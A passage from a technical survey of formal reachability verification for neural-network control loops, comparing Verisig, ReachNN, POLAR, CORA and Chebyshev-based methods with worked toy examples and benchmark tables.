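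In a sample-and-hold loop, the guard of the first glue transition is that one control period has passed. The system then jumps into the network, runs through its layers and returns to the plant with a new value of u. Physical time has a separate clock, which stays constant, along with all the plant's variables, while the system integrates through the network in artificial time.

The model therefore treats the network's computation as instantaneous. To account for computing time, an engineer has to add a hold that keeps the previous command active until the new one is ready.

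### Where the approximation enters

The combined hybrid system describes the loop exactly, but the tools cannot generally compute its reachable sets exactly. Ivanov and colleagues considered two tools, dReach and Flow*. dReach has a theoretical guarantee that it decides questions up to a small tolerance δ in the constraints. In their trials, however, it could not handle more than a few dozen variables, and a layer with 16 neurons needs 32 variables. Flow* offers no such guarantee, but it handled a few hundred variables, so they used it in their experiments.

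Flow* represents sets with Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the domain. Flow* follows a differential equation in small time steps and computes a Taylor model for each step. Together these form a flowpipe, a chain of sets that contains all the trajectories.

The polynomials come from Picard iteration. For the second toy loop, the equation dg/dt = x(1 − g²) with g(0) = 0 is equivalent to

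g(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x(1 − g(s)²) ds

Inserting the guess g = 0 on the right gives a better guess, xt. Inserting xt gives xt − x³t³/3. The next round adds 2x⁵t⁵/15 and a term of higher degree, which can go into the error interval. At t = 1 the polynomial is x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15, and on [−1, 1] it differs from tanh(x) by less than 0.039. The next state is then

x' = x³/3 − 2x⁵/15 + an error in [−0.039, 0.039]

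The polynomial part stays between −0.2 and 0.2, so x' lies in [−0.239, 0.239], which is almost exactly the true range. The terms x and −x cancel because the Taylor model expresses the state and the command in the same variable, much as a star expresses both in its weights α.

A real control loop is harder to verify than one neuron over a single step. Flow* integrates every layer at every control step and carries the error interval along, using interval arithmetic to bound it. Large weights make this harder because they widen the range of z, and g changes at a speed proportional to z. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues therefore kept the norm of the sigmoid weights below 1 during training in their Mountain Car demonstration. This also improved the training, but it means the controller was partly designed to be easy to verify.

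Flow* is also a general-purpose tool. For example, it does not take advantage of the fact that a sigmoid is always increasing, which a specialized tool could do.

### The Mountain Car study

Mountain Car is a standard problem in reinforcement learning. A car with a weak engine stands in a valley and has to climb the hill on the right. It cannot do so directly, so it first has to drive up the left hill to gain momentum. With position p and velocity v, the model is

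p' = p + v
v' = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025·cos(3p)

The command u lies between −1 and 1. The car starts at rest with p between −0.6 and −0.4. The model also limits the position to between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity to between −0.07 and 0.07, which adds modes for when the car hits one of these limits.

Each step reduces the reward by 0.1u², and reaching the goal adds 100. By convention, a controller has solved the problem if its average reward over 100 random runs is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove that the reward is at least 90 from every initial position, which is a stronger requirement. Their network has two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output.

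They divided the initial positions into 13 intervals and ran Flow* on each. It verified 12, which together cover −0.59 to −0.4, in 465 to 1,424 seconds each. The total was about three hours. For ten of these intervals, the car provably arrives within 100 steps. Since each step costs at most 0.1, this alone guarantees a reward of at least 90. For the two leftmost verified intervals, the bounds were 109 and 112 steps, so the proof also had to bound how hard the controller pushes.

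Flow* could not verify the thirteenth interval, from −0.6 to −0.59. Ivanov and colleagues found a real counterexample there, so the failure was not merely a result of approximation. A car that starts at −0.6 earns a reward of only 88. They suspect that training included too few runs from that end of the starting range and suggest retraining the network with more of them. The rest of the interval remains undecided, because one counterexample does not show which neighbouring positions also fail. Exact stars would have identified them all, but they cannot handle the cosine.

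The cosine was also a problem because Flow* supports it in differential equations but not in the resets that make up a discrete-time model. The workaround was a separate mode that computes the cosine by integration, just as the network's modes compute the sigmoid. This adds some approximation error.

### Why the initial set had to be split

The controller behaves very differently depending on where the car starts. It begins with large negative commands from the far left and small ones from further right. A single Taylor model for the whole range of starting positions would have to cover all these behaviours, and its error interval would grow quickly as the car's possible paths spread out. Even for the narrow interval from −0.5 to −0.48, the computed sets widened noticeably once the car came back down the left hill, although they stayed tight enough for the proof.

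A large initial set can also create extra cases. If some of the cars in a set hit the left boundary and others do not, Flow* has to follow both branches. This is why the intervals at the right end took longer than most.

Splitting requires a separate run for each interval, but the runs are independent, so several computers can share them. Ivanov and colleagues chose the 13 intervals, which are between 0.005 and 0.03 wide, by trial and error. According to the demonstration paper, this is the most labour-intensive part of using Verisig.

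### The quadrotor study

In the second study, a quadrotor follows a planned path between obstacles. Six state variables give its position and velocity relative to the plan. The network imitates a model predictive controller, which repeatedly solves an optimization problem to plan ahead. The network has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and chooses among eight actions, each combining a high or low setting for pitch, roll and thrust.

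The quadrotor starts with a horizontal offset of up to 0.05 metres in each of two directions. It must stay within 0.32 metres of the plan for 30 control steps, which is enough to avoid the obstacles. Ivanov and colleagues divided the initial offsets into 16 squares. Flow* verified all of them, taking 647 to 3,534 seconds for each and about seven and a half hours in total.

The study was harder than Mountain Car mainly because of the eight separate actions. If states in the current set lead to different actions, the tool has to follow each action as a separate path. Each path can split again at the next step, so the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The smooth neurons avoid the splitting that makes ReLU networks hard to verify, but choosing among discrete actions at the output also causes splitting.

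Ivanov and colleagues also timed the analysis of networks without a plant, with two to ten layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. The time grew in proportion to the number of layers, because each layer repeats the same kind of computation. With a mixed-integer encoding, the time grew exponentially with the number of layers.

### Approximating the neurons directly

*Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) approximates each neuron's activation function directly with a Taylor polynomial and a guaranteed error bound. This avoids integrating a differential equation, which is a roundabout way to compute a known function.

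The plant analysis already supplies Taylor models for the network's inputs. For each layer, the new algorithm then works as follows:

1. It applies the layer's weights and offsets to the Taylor models.
2. It uses interval arithmetic to find a range for each neuron's input.
3. It expands the sigmoid or tanh around the middle of that range.
4. It bounds the error with Taylor's theorem, using the largest and smallest values of the next derivative on the range.
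5. It inserts the Taylor model from step 1 into the result.

The range from step 2 serves only to bound the error. The neuron's output is still a polynomial in the original variables, which preserves its dependence on the state. The network is still a hybrid system in form, with a mode for each layer, but all the computation now happens in the resets.

For the second toy loop, the range is [−1, 1] and its middle is 0. The degree-two Taylor expansion of tanh around 0 is x, because the quadratic term is zero. By Taylor's theorem, the error is x³/6 times the third derivative at some point in the range. The third derivative of tanh lies between −2 and 2/3, so the error is at most 1/3 in magnitude. The next state therefore lies in [−1/3, 1/3], which is somewhat wider than the true range.

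Splitting works so well because the error bound in the same formula is proportional to the cube of the interval's length. If the initial interval has length 0.5 instead of 2, no point is more than 0.25 from the middle, and the error is at most 0.25³/3, or about 0.005, which is 64 times smaller than the bound for length 2. A higher-degree polynomial also reduces the error, but it has more terms to carry through the layers.

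Ivanov and colleagues compared the two versions on four problems, again dividing the initial states by hand:

| Problem | Number of subsets | With integration | With direct approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | not uniform | mostly over 10 minutes | mostly about 30 seconds |
| Cruise control | 20 | over 9 hours | about 25 minutes |
| Racing car | 40 | over a day for some | under an hour |
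| Quadrotor | 16 | slower | smaller gain |

The times are per subset. The quadrotor's speedup was smaller because the plant analysis, which did not change, takes up more of its computation. Tests on isolated networks also showed smaller error intervals, so the speedup did not reduce precision.

The method can handle the racing car, which drives down a hallway, takes a right turn and has to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. Its network has two layers of 64 tanh neurons and receives 21 distance measurements from a laser scanner. The formula for each measurement depends on which wall the beam hits, so a set of possible positions can again lead to several paths. Flow* does not support the inverse tangent, so the analysis sets the car's slip angle to zero, a simplification that is reasonable at low speed.

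### Verisig 2.0

Even with direct approximation, the error intervals grow from layer to layer. The main cause is multiplication. When a tool multiplies two Taylor models (p₁, I₁) and (p₂, I₂), the new error interval is

Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂

where Int(p) is an interval that contains all values of the polynomial p. A loose interval for p thus enlarges the error in every product. The intervals are often loose because, taken together, they describe a box aligned with the coordinate axes. If two variables always move together from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), the true set is a diagonal line, but the box around it is a full square. This loss is called the wrapping effect.

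*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, reduces it in two ways. The first is preconditioning, which rotates the coordinates to fit the set before the tool evaluates the neurons. At each layer, the tool factors the matrix M of the Taylor models' linear terms as M = QR, where Q is a rotation or reflection and R is triangular. It then computes the Taylor models of the activation functions using Q alone and substitutes the remaining terms back in.

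The second technique is shrink wrapping, which helps over long horizons. Once the error interval is large, a Taylor model is little better than plain interval arithmetic. Shrink wrapping replaces it with a slightly larger set that has no error interval, so later steps can again track the whole set with polynomials. Verisig 2.0 does this when the error interval exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the total range. The new set is a box, so it loses the relations between the state variables, as merging stars into a box does. For this reason, the tool should not shrink wrap too often.

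Verisig 2.0 also computes the neurons of a layer in parallel. In tests on 17 combinations of plant and network, it proved that the loop reaches its goal for 16 of them, while the previous version did so for 11. The table gives some of the times.

| Problem | Network | Previous version | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark B5 | 3 × 100 sigmoid | 1,063 s | 196 s | 51 s |
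| Cruise control | 3 × 20 tanh | unknown | 1,512 s | 529 s |
| Mountain Car, small | 2 × 16 sigmoid | 33 s | 52 s | 48 s |
| Mountain Car, large | 2 × 200 sigmoid | unknown | 4,311 s | 1,241 s |
| Quadrotor | 2 × 20 tanh | 703 s | 697 s | 636 s |
| Racing car | 2 × 64 tanh | 52,021 s | 3,654 s | 3,411 s |

B5 is a plant with three state variables and a cubic term. The paper's headline speed-up of 21 times over the previous version comes from B5, but it compares Verisig 2.0 on 40 cores with the previous version on one. On a single core, Verisig 2.0 was about five times faster. The racing car is better evidence for the new technique, because Verisig 2.0 was 14 times faster there on one core.

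The additional work made Verisig 2.0 slower on the small Mountain Car network and brought almost no improvement on the quadrotor. Verisig 2.0 failed to verify only one problem, a two-variable plant with a tanh network. The other three tools in the comparison, including the polynomial-based ReachNN*, also failed to verify it.

The error interval still grew much faster with the larger Mountain Car networks. Ivanov and colleagues left open which sizes, depths and weights make a network easier to verify.

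### The approach since 2021

Verisig no longer takes part in the yearly competition for closed-loop verification tools. It entered in 2019 and 2021 (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, 2021), and Sasaki and colleagues (2026) mention it only as an earlier participant. None of the four tools in the 2026 competition turns neurons into differential equations. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the original translation as a way to reuse existing reachability tools and notes the later move to Taylor models.

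Other parts of the approach remain in use. CROWN-Reach, one of the four competitors, uses the Flow* library for the plant and combines its Taylor models symbolically with linear bounds on the network. *POLAR-Express* (2023) presents another tool for loops with neural controllers. The tool gave the fastest and tightest results in a comparison with six others.

Ivanov's group, now at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is still developing Verisig and has extended it to controllers that are not neural networks. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) consider controllers that choose each command by running a few steps of gradient descent on a cost function. They treat each gradient step as a mode, much as Verisig treats each layer of a network, and hold the plant's state fixed while the steps run.

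This problem is harder because the controller plans several commands ahead, and each command adds a variable. The standard form of shrink wrapping puts a box around all the variables at once, which adds too much error when there are many. Le and colleagues therefore wrap the plant's variables and the controller's variables separately.

They tested the method on a planar quadcopter and on a cart that balances a pole, each for five seconds of operation. The computation took 71 minutes for the quadcopter and almost five and a half hours for the cart. The initial sets were tiny, with the quadcopter's starting position varying by 0.00001 metres in each direction and the cart's by 0.0001 metres in total.

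## Replacing the controller with a polynomial and an error bound

Exact stars need a piecewise linear network, and Verisig's translation needs sigmoid or tanh neurons. A polynomial with an error bound works for networks with any of these activations, or a mix of them, because polynomials can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded set. But the result is an over-approximation even for ReLU networks, for which stars can give exact results.

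On the current set X of states, the verifier looks for a polynomial p and a number ε such that

κ(x) ∈ p(x) + [−ε, ε] for every x in X,

where κ is the function the network represents. It then replaces the command u with p(x) + e, where e can be anything from −ε to ε. Apart from e, the command is still a function of the state. An interval for u would lose this link.

### A cubic for the second toy loop

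In the second toy loop, u = −tanh(x), x' = x + u, and x starts in [−1, 1]. The Taylor series of tanh begins with x − x³/3, and on [−1, 1] tanh(x) lies within 0.095 of this cubic. The next state is therefore

x' = x − (x − x³/3) − e = x³/3 − e, with e in [−0.095, 0.095]

The term x³/3 lies between −0.333 and 0.333, so x' lies in about [−0.428, 0.428]. The true set is about [−0.238, 0.238] and interval arithmetic gave [−1.76, 1.76], so the cubic removes about seven eighths of the excess width.

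The rest of the excess comes from letting the error take either sign. At x = 1, tanh is 0.095 above the cubic, so the next state is 0.333 − 0.095 = 0.238. The error interval also allows an error of −0.095, which gives 0.428.

The straight line x, with an error bound of 0.24, gave a tighter range of [−0.24, 0.24], but x cancels and leaves only the error term, so nothing links the next state to the initial state. With the cubic, most of the next state is still a polynomial in the initial x, and the verifier can use this link in later steps.

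### ReachNN: one polynomial for the whole network

ReachNN builds its polynomial from the network's outputs on a grid of states, so it does not need a formula for each activation function. For a function f on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)^(d−k), summed over k = 0, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. The factors that multiply the values f(k/d) are never negative and add up to 1. B(x) is therefore a weighted average of the sampled values, with the most weight on samples near x. With several inputs, the grid extends in every direction.

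At each control step, ReachNN works as follows:

1. It puts a box around the current set of states and rescales it to the unit box.
2. It evaluates the network at the grid points and forms the Bernstein polynomial.
3. It computes a bound on the error.
4. It inserts the Taylor model of the current set into the polynomial and adds the error interval.
5. It passes the result to Flow*, which computes the plant's motion until the next control step.

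For the toy loop and degree 3, the grid points are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The Bernstein polynomial is about 0.812x − 0.051x³. It stays within 0.063 of tanh(x), and the next state lies in about [−0.30, 0.30]. This is tighter than the Taylor cubic's result because the Bernstein polynomial uses values from across the whole interval.

### Bounding the error

Finding a guaranteed error bound is the hard part. ReachNN starts from a Lipschitz constant L of the network, a number such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. A layer's constant is the norm of its weight matrix times the steepest slope of its activation function. That slope is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh and ReLU. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the network. ReachNN gets a smaller L by finding the range of inputs each neuron can receive and using only the slopes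 that occur in that range.

A theorem about Bernstein polynomials then gives an error bound directly. For a box with m inputs, polynomial degrees d₁, …, dₘ and longest side w, it is

ε = (L/2) · w · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ)

For the toy loop, L = 1, w = 2 and d = 3, so ε = 0.577, about nine times the true error. A bound of 0.063 would require a degree of about 250 by this formula.

ReachNN therefore usually relies on sampling. It divides the box into small cells and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each cell. From the centre to any point in the cell, each function can change by at most L times half the cell's diagonal, so the error anywhere in the cell is at most the error at the centre plus L times the full diagonal. The largest of these cell bounds is a guaranteed bound on the error over the whole box.

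In the toy loop, 200 cells are enough to keep the added margin at 0.01. The number of cells per input is L·w·√m divided by the margin. Four inputs with the same width and L would need 400 cells per input, or 400⁴ ≈ 26 billion in total. Real sets are usually much narrower, but the numbers of cells and polynomial terms still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### ReachNN against Sherlock and Verisig

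Sherlock, an earlier tool for ReLU controllers, also uses polynomials. It fits them to sampled network outputs by regression, with separate polynomials for different pieces of the state set if necessary. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) lists mixed-integer programming as one of Sherlock's core techniques. The mixed-integer programming uses the on/off structure of ReLU, so Sherlock does not support sigmoid or tanh.

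Huang and colleagues compared ReachNN with Sherlock and Verisig on six nonlinear plants with two to four state variables. Each plant had one ReLU, one sigmoid, one tanh and one mixed-network controller. The tools had to prove that the loop reaches a goal region. The table gives the time in seconds for each successful proof, with a dash where the tool found none.

| Plant | ReLU: ReachNN | ReLU: Sherlock | Sigmoid: ReachNN | Sigmoid: Verisig | Tanh: ReachNN | Tanh: Verisig | Mixed: ReachNN |
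|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,184 | 41 | 779 | – | – | – | 589 |
| 2 | 128 | 3 | 280 | – | – | – | 543 |
| 3 | 982 | 139 | 1,467 | 27 | 1,481 | 26 | – |
| 4 | 396 | 19 | 253 | 7 | 244 | 7 | 108 |
| 5 | 5,487 | 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | 7,842 | 33 | – | 34 | – | 35 | 10,032 |

Only ReachNN could handle the six mixed networks. It verified four of them, three that combine ReLU with tanh and one, for plant 4, that combines ReLU with the sigmoid. ReachNN and Verisig each verified six of the 12 sigmoid and tanh networks. ReachNN succeeded with the sigmoid networks for plants 1 and 2, where Verisig's sets grew too large. Verisig verified the sigmoid and tanh networks for plant 6 in about 35 seconds each, while ReachNN failed on both and spent nine hours on the sigmoid one.

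Whenever another tool also succeeded, ReachNN was slower. On the sigmoid network for plant 3, ReachNN took 1,467 seconds and Verisig took 27. Sherlock verified all six ReLU networks and was between 7 and 457 times faster than ReachNN. The results support ReachNN as a general method, but not as the best choice for a network that a specialized tool can handle.

Huang and colleagues attribute the long running times to the number of samples. On the initial box for plant 2, the polynomials for the sigmoid and tanh networks had sampled errors on the order of 0.0001, but the reported error bounds were about 0.02, so most of the conservatism came from bounding the error.

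A large Lipschitz constant can also make a network impossible to analyse this way. For a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, Huang and colleagues computed a constant of 874.5, and the error bound became too large by the tenth step. They then trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. Its constant was 14.7, and the computed sets were much tighter. Any proof obtained with the second network applies only to that network, so the engineer has to deploy it instead of the original.

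### Other ways to treat the network as a whole

Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, avoid the large number of terms by using only a first-order Taylor expansion of the whole network around the centre c of the current set. With n inputs, the expansion has n + 1 coefficients for each output: the value at c and the n entries of the gradient there. A bound on the second derivatives limits the error, so the method requires smooth activation functions.

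In the toy loop, the first-order Taylor expansion of tanh at 0 is x. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in magnitude, so the error is at most 0.77/2 = 0.385. The bound is proportional to the square of the set's width, so Sharifi and Fazlyab split large sets into smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant instead of a polynomial. They treat the state at time t as a function of the initial state and prove that this function has a Lipschitz constant if the plant and controller do. An optimisation procedure then runs the loop from selected initial states and uses the constant to bound the minimum and maximum of each state variable. Errors do not build up from one computed set to the next, because every run starts from a single state. However, the bound on the Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with time, and an estimate below the true constant would make the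 result unsound.

### POLAR: one neuron at a time

Once a layer has applied its weights, each neuron has a single input. A polynomial for one neuron therefore needs only one variable, and its size grows in proportion to its degree. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) uses this to avoid ReachNN's grid over all inputs. It passes a Taylor model through the network layer by layer, much as the later version of Verisig does, but it approximates neurons and handles the errors between layers differently.

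For each layer, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein approximation of the activation functions and keeps whichever gives the smaller error interval at the layer's output. It compares them after inserting the Taylor model because the more accurate approximation can end up with the larger error interval. Huang and colleagues give an example with two cubic approximations of the sigmoid. The error interval of the more accurate one is a little over half as wide as the other's at first, but almost twice as wide after they insert the same Taylor model into both.

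ReLU has no derivative at zero, so POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial there. ReLU is also convex, which means that its Bernstein polynomial never falls below it, and the gap is largest at zero. This gives an exact error bound without sampling. On [−1, 1] the polynomial of degree 2 is (1 + x)²/4. The gap at zero is 0.25, so

ReLU(x) ∈ (1 + x)²/4 − 0.125 + [−0.125, 0.125]

Applying this to both neurons of the first toy loop gives

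u ∈ −(1 + x)²/4 + (1 − x)²/4 + [−0.25, 0.25] = −x + [−0.25, 0.25]

The next state x + u therefore lies in [−0.25, 0.25]. Interval arithmetic gave [−2, 2], and exact stars gave the true set {0}. The polynomial preserves the controller's tendency to cancel x but smooths the corner at zero.

POLAR's other main technique, the symbolic remainder, reduces the wrapping error that builds up as error intervals pass from one layer to the next. Each layer multiplies the intervals by a matrix, and the error comes from putting a new box around the result every time. For example, turning a square by 45 degrees twice and drawing a new upright box each time gives a box with sides twice as long. Combining the two turns first gives a 90-degree turn, which maps the square onto itself. POLAR likewise stores the error intervals with the matrices that act on them, multiplies the matrices together, and computes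 the final box only at the end. The work grows with the square of the number of layers.

The techniques were tested on a quadrotor model with 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. With an initial radius of 0.2 and degree 3, plain Taylor models gave an error interval 0.0090 wide for one state variable after 50 steps. Adding Bernstein polynomials reduced the width to 0.0078, adding symbolic remainders reduced it to 0.0019, and adding both reduced it to 0.0016. Symbolic remainders brought most of the improvement for this smooth network. With a radius of 0.4, however, only the run that used both techniques at degree 4 completed all 50 steps, although POLAR used Bernstein polynomials for only 3% of the neurons.

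That run took 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0 needed more than five hours for the first three steps, and at the fourth its error intervals reached 10¹⁵. On ReachNN's six plants, POLAR verified all 24 controllers in at most 38 seconds each. ReachNN*, a faster GPU version of ReachNN, took 13,350 seconds on one controller and failed on four.

### CORA: polynomial zonotopes

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, also approximate one neuron at a time, but they store the sets differently. A polynomial zonotope contains all points

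x = c + m₁(α)g₁ + … + mₕ(α)gₕ + β₁r₁ + … + β_q r_q

where c is the centre, the g's and r's are fixed vectors, and every α and β ranges over [−1, 1]. Each m(α) is a product of powers of the α's, such as α₁³α₂. The same α can appear in several terms, which records how the coordinates depend on each other. Each β appears only once and usually represents an error.

A polynomial zonotope can be curved, unlike a star. For example, the points (α, α²) form an arc of a parabola. Applying a polynomial to a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial in the same factors, so the format suits this approach.

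For each neuron, the CORA toolbox finds the range of the input, approximates the activation function with a quadratic polynomial on that range, and adds the error as a new β term. For the sigmoid and tanh, it fits the quadratic by regression to ten sampled points. It then bounds the error by comparing the quadratic with the activation function at points close enough together that the difference cannot change by more than 0.001 between them. The sampling takes little computation because each neuron has only one input.

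In the second toy loop, the initial state is x = α. Since tanh is symmetric about the origin, the quadratic fit on [−1, 1] has no squared term, and regression gives the line 0.819x with an error of at most 0.058. The sets are then

- command: u = −0.819α + 0.058β
- next state: x' = α − 0.819α + 0.058β = 0.181α + 0.058β

The next state lies in [−0.239, 0.239], almost exactly the true range. As with star sets, the state and the command share α, so their terms partly cancel. In real control loops, CORA preserves this link by passing a joint set of states and commands to the plant analysis.

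Kochdumper and colleagues found that regression usually gave better results than Taylor expansion for the sigmoid and tanh. For ReLU, they preferred a parabola that meets the function at both ends of the range. On [−1, 1], this parabola is (1 + x)²/4, which POLAR also uses.

The number of terms limits this method, because squaring a sum of h terms produces about h²/2 products, and this happens again in every layer. CORA therefore merges small terms into the error part. It can also switch to linear approximations in the deeper layers, as it did in tests on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

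The following table compares CORA with POLAR on some of the same problems. Kochdumper and colleagues took POLAR's times from the POLAR paper, so the two tools ran on different computers.

| Problem | Activation | POLAR | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | sigmoid | 23 s | 2 s |
| Plant 1 | tanh | 25 s | 8 s |
| Plant 2 | sigmoid | 10 s | 1 s |
| Plant 2 | tanh | 3 s | failed |
| Plant 3 | tanh | 38 s | 3 s |
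| Plant 5 | tanh | 31 s | 2 s |
| Cruise control | tanh | 312 s | 2 s |

Hardware differences cannot explain a factor of 156 on the cruise-control problem. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute CORA's advantage to the β terms, which keep the errors separate instead of collecting them in one fast-growing box. However, POLAR verified the tanh network for plant 2 in three seconds, while CORA could not verify it.

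### How far a Taylor polynomial reaches

A higher degree does not always make a Taylor polynomial more accurate. At x = 1, the Taylor polynomials of tanh around 0 have errors of 0.095, 0.038 and 0.016 for degrees 3, 5 and 7. At x = 2 the errors are 1.63, 2.64 and 4.27, so each additional term makes the approximation worse.

Tanh is smooth for every real input, but it becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±iπ/2, which are called poles. A Taylor series converges only inside the circle in the complex plane that is centred at its expansion point and reaches to the nearest pole. For tanh expanded at 0, the radius is π/2, or about 1.57, so the series converges at x = 1 but not at x = 2. The sigmoid's nearest poles to 0 are at ±iπ, so its series expanded at 0 has radius π.

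Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, work out what this means for verification. Let d be the distance from the centre of a neuron's input range to the nearest pole. They prove that for large N, a Taylor polynomial of degree N can meet an error tolerance tol only if half the width of the range is at most about

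d · tol^(1/N)

For tolerances below 1, this limit rises towards d as the degree increases but never passes it. A higher degree therefore helps inside the circle but cannot extend the method beyond it.

For a tanh neuron with an input range centred at m, d = √(m² + π²/4). This is smallest at m = 0, where tanh is steepest and the command changes fastest. If the neuron computes tanh(x/τ) with a small τ, the curve is steeper and the poles move closer, to ±iπτ/2. The Taylor series therefore has its smallest radius of convergence where a controller switches sharply from one command to another.

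### Chebyshev polynomials

Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev interpolant, which matches the function at N + 1 points spread across the whole range, closer together near the ends. Its error shrinks as the degree increases as long as no pole lies on the range, so there is no maximum width. The degree required grows roughly in proportion to the width.

For the toy loop and degree 3, the points are about ±0.383 and ±0.924. The resulting cubic, 0.988x − 0.235x³, stays within 0.009 of tanh(x).

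| Enclosure of tanh(x) on [−1, 1] | Error bound | Next state within |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | none | ±1.762 |
| Taylor cubic | 0.095 | ±0.428 |
| Bernstein cubic | 0.063 | ±0.302 |
| Chebyshev cubic | 0.009 | ±0.256 |
| True set | 0 | ±0.238 |

The regression line gave a slightly tighter range for this one step, but its error term was six times as large. The Chebyshev result is still almost entirely a polynomial in the initial state, which makes it more useful in later steps.

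The difference is much greater when the range extends beyond the poles. Xie and Alanwar computed the largest error of each type of polynomial for the sigmoid on [−4, 4], where the pole distance is π:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 0.010 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Bernstein polynomials also converge here, but so slowly that doubling the degree from 32 to 64 only halves the error.

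Some reachability tools for neural controllers use alternatives to Taylor expansion, although Xie and Alanwar describe it as the universal default. CORA's regression uses samples from the whole range, so it does not depend on the circle of convergence, and POLAR can switch to a Bernstein polynomial. Verisig 2.0 uses only Taylor polynomials for the neurons, so the circle of convergence limits it.

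### The effect in closed loops

Xie and Alanwar tested both types of polynomial in the same polynomial-zonotope program, so that only the polynomial differed. They started with published benchmarks with the original initial sets, including cruise control and TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight. Both versions proved every requirement, and the sets they computed agreed to eight digits. The sets in these problems are so narrow that the choice of polynomial makes no difference.

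They then enlarged TORA's initial set until the analysis failed. With the sigmoid controller and degree 4, the Taylor version worked up to 76 times the original width and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. Raising the Taylor degree to 8 did not help. With the tanh controller, the limits were 108 times for Taylor and 181 times for Chebyshev. For cruise control, the Chebyshev version could handle an initial set only 5% wider.

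A modest improvement can still decide whether a proof succeeds. The Taylor and Chebyshev versions gave different results on two oscillators without neural controllers, one with a sigmoid that adjusts the damping and one with a fraction in its damping term. For certain initial sets, the Taylor version's sets blew up after 21 and 17 of the 100 steps, respectively, and it returned "unknown". The Chebyshev version proved the same requirements.

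These gains are far smaller than you would expect from the errors on a single neuron. Both versions put a box around the error part of the set at every step, and for wide sets this wrapping error eventually dominates. Xie and Alanwar also narrowed the gap by improving the Taylor error bounds. The Chebyshev version could handle initial sets 33% to 38% wider than the Taylor version in the first experiments, but only 9% to 22% wider after this improvement.

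Splitting the initial set can also make Taylor polynomials work. In one test on the oscillator with the fraction, the Taylor version failed on the whole set and then succeeded on two subsets, taking three runs in total, while the Chebyshev version needed only one. In the harder tests, the Chebyshev version had to split the set too.

All of these proofs concern a discrete-time model. When differential equations describe the plant, Xie and Alanwar approximate its motion over each time step with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta formula, which introduces a small error. To cover the original plant, a verifier would have to bound this error, add the bound to the set at every step, and enclose the motion between steps. Existing methods can compute both the error bound and the enclosure, but the experiments leave them out.

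Higher degrees also require a lot of computation when there are many state variables. A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables can have 1,820 terms. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) therefore use Taylor models only for the plant, keeping only the linear terms and a few quadratic ones. For the network they use upper and lower linear bounds, which graphics processors can compute efficiently. They applied this to systems with up to 72 dimensions.

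## Enclosing every activation between straight lines

Linear relaxation replaces each activation function with two straight lines, one that stays on or above the function over the neuron's input range and one that stays on or below it. Like the polynomial methods, it works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh but is not exact even for ReLU networks. It consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it is fast even for large networks.

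### The triangle around ReLU

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, ReLU is the line z, and if u ≤ 0, it is the line 0, so no approximation is necessary. The difficult case is l < 0 < u. ReLU is convex, so the line through its endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u) never falls below it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least z. Together with the upper line, these two bounds form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex set containing the graph between l and u. On [−1, 1], the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which is 0.5 above ReLU at z = 0.

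A method that needs a single lower line can use sz for any slope s between 0 and 1. In the first toy loop, the next state is x' = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1]. For an upper bound on x', ReLU(x) has a minus sign, so its lower line sx takes its place. ReLU(−x) has a plus sign, so its upper line (1 − x)/2 takes its place:

x' ≤ x − sx + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 + (1/2 − s)x

With s = 1/2, the x terms cancel and x' is at most 0.5. By symmetry, it is at least −0.5. The resulting range, [−0.5, 0.5], is a quarter as wide as the interval result [−2, 2], but still wider than the true set, {0}.

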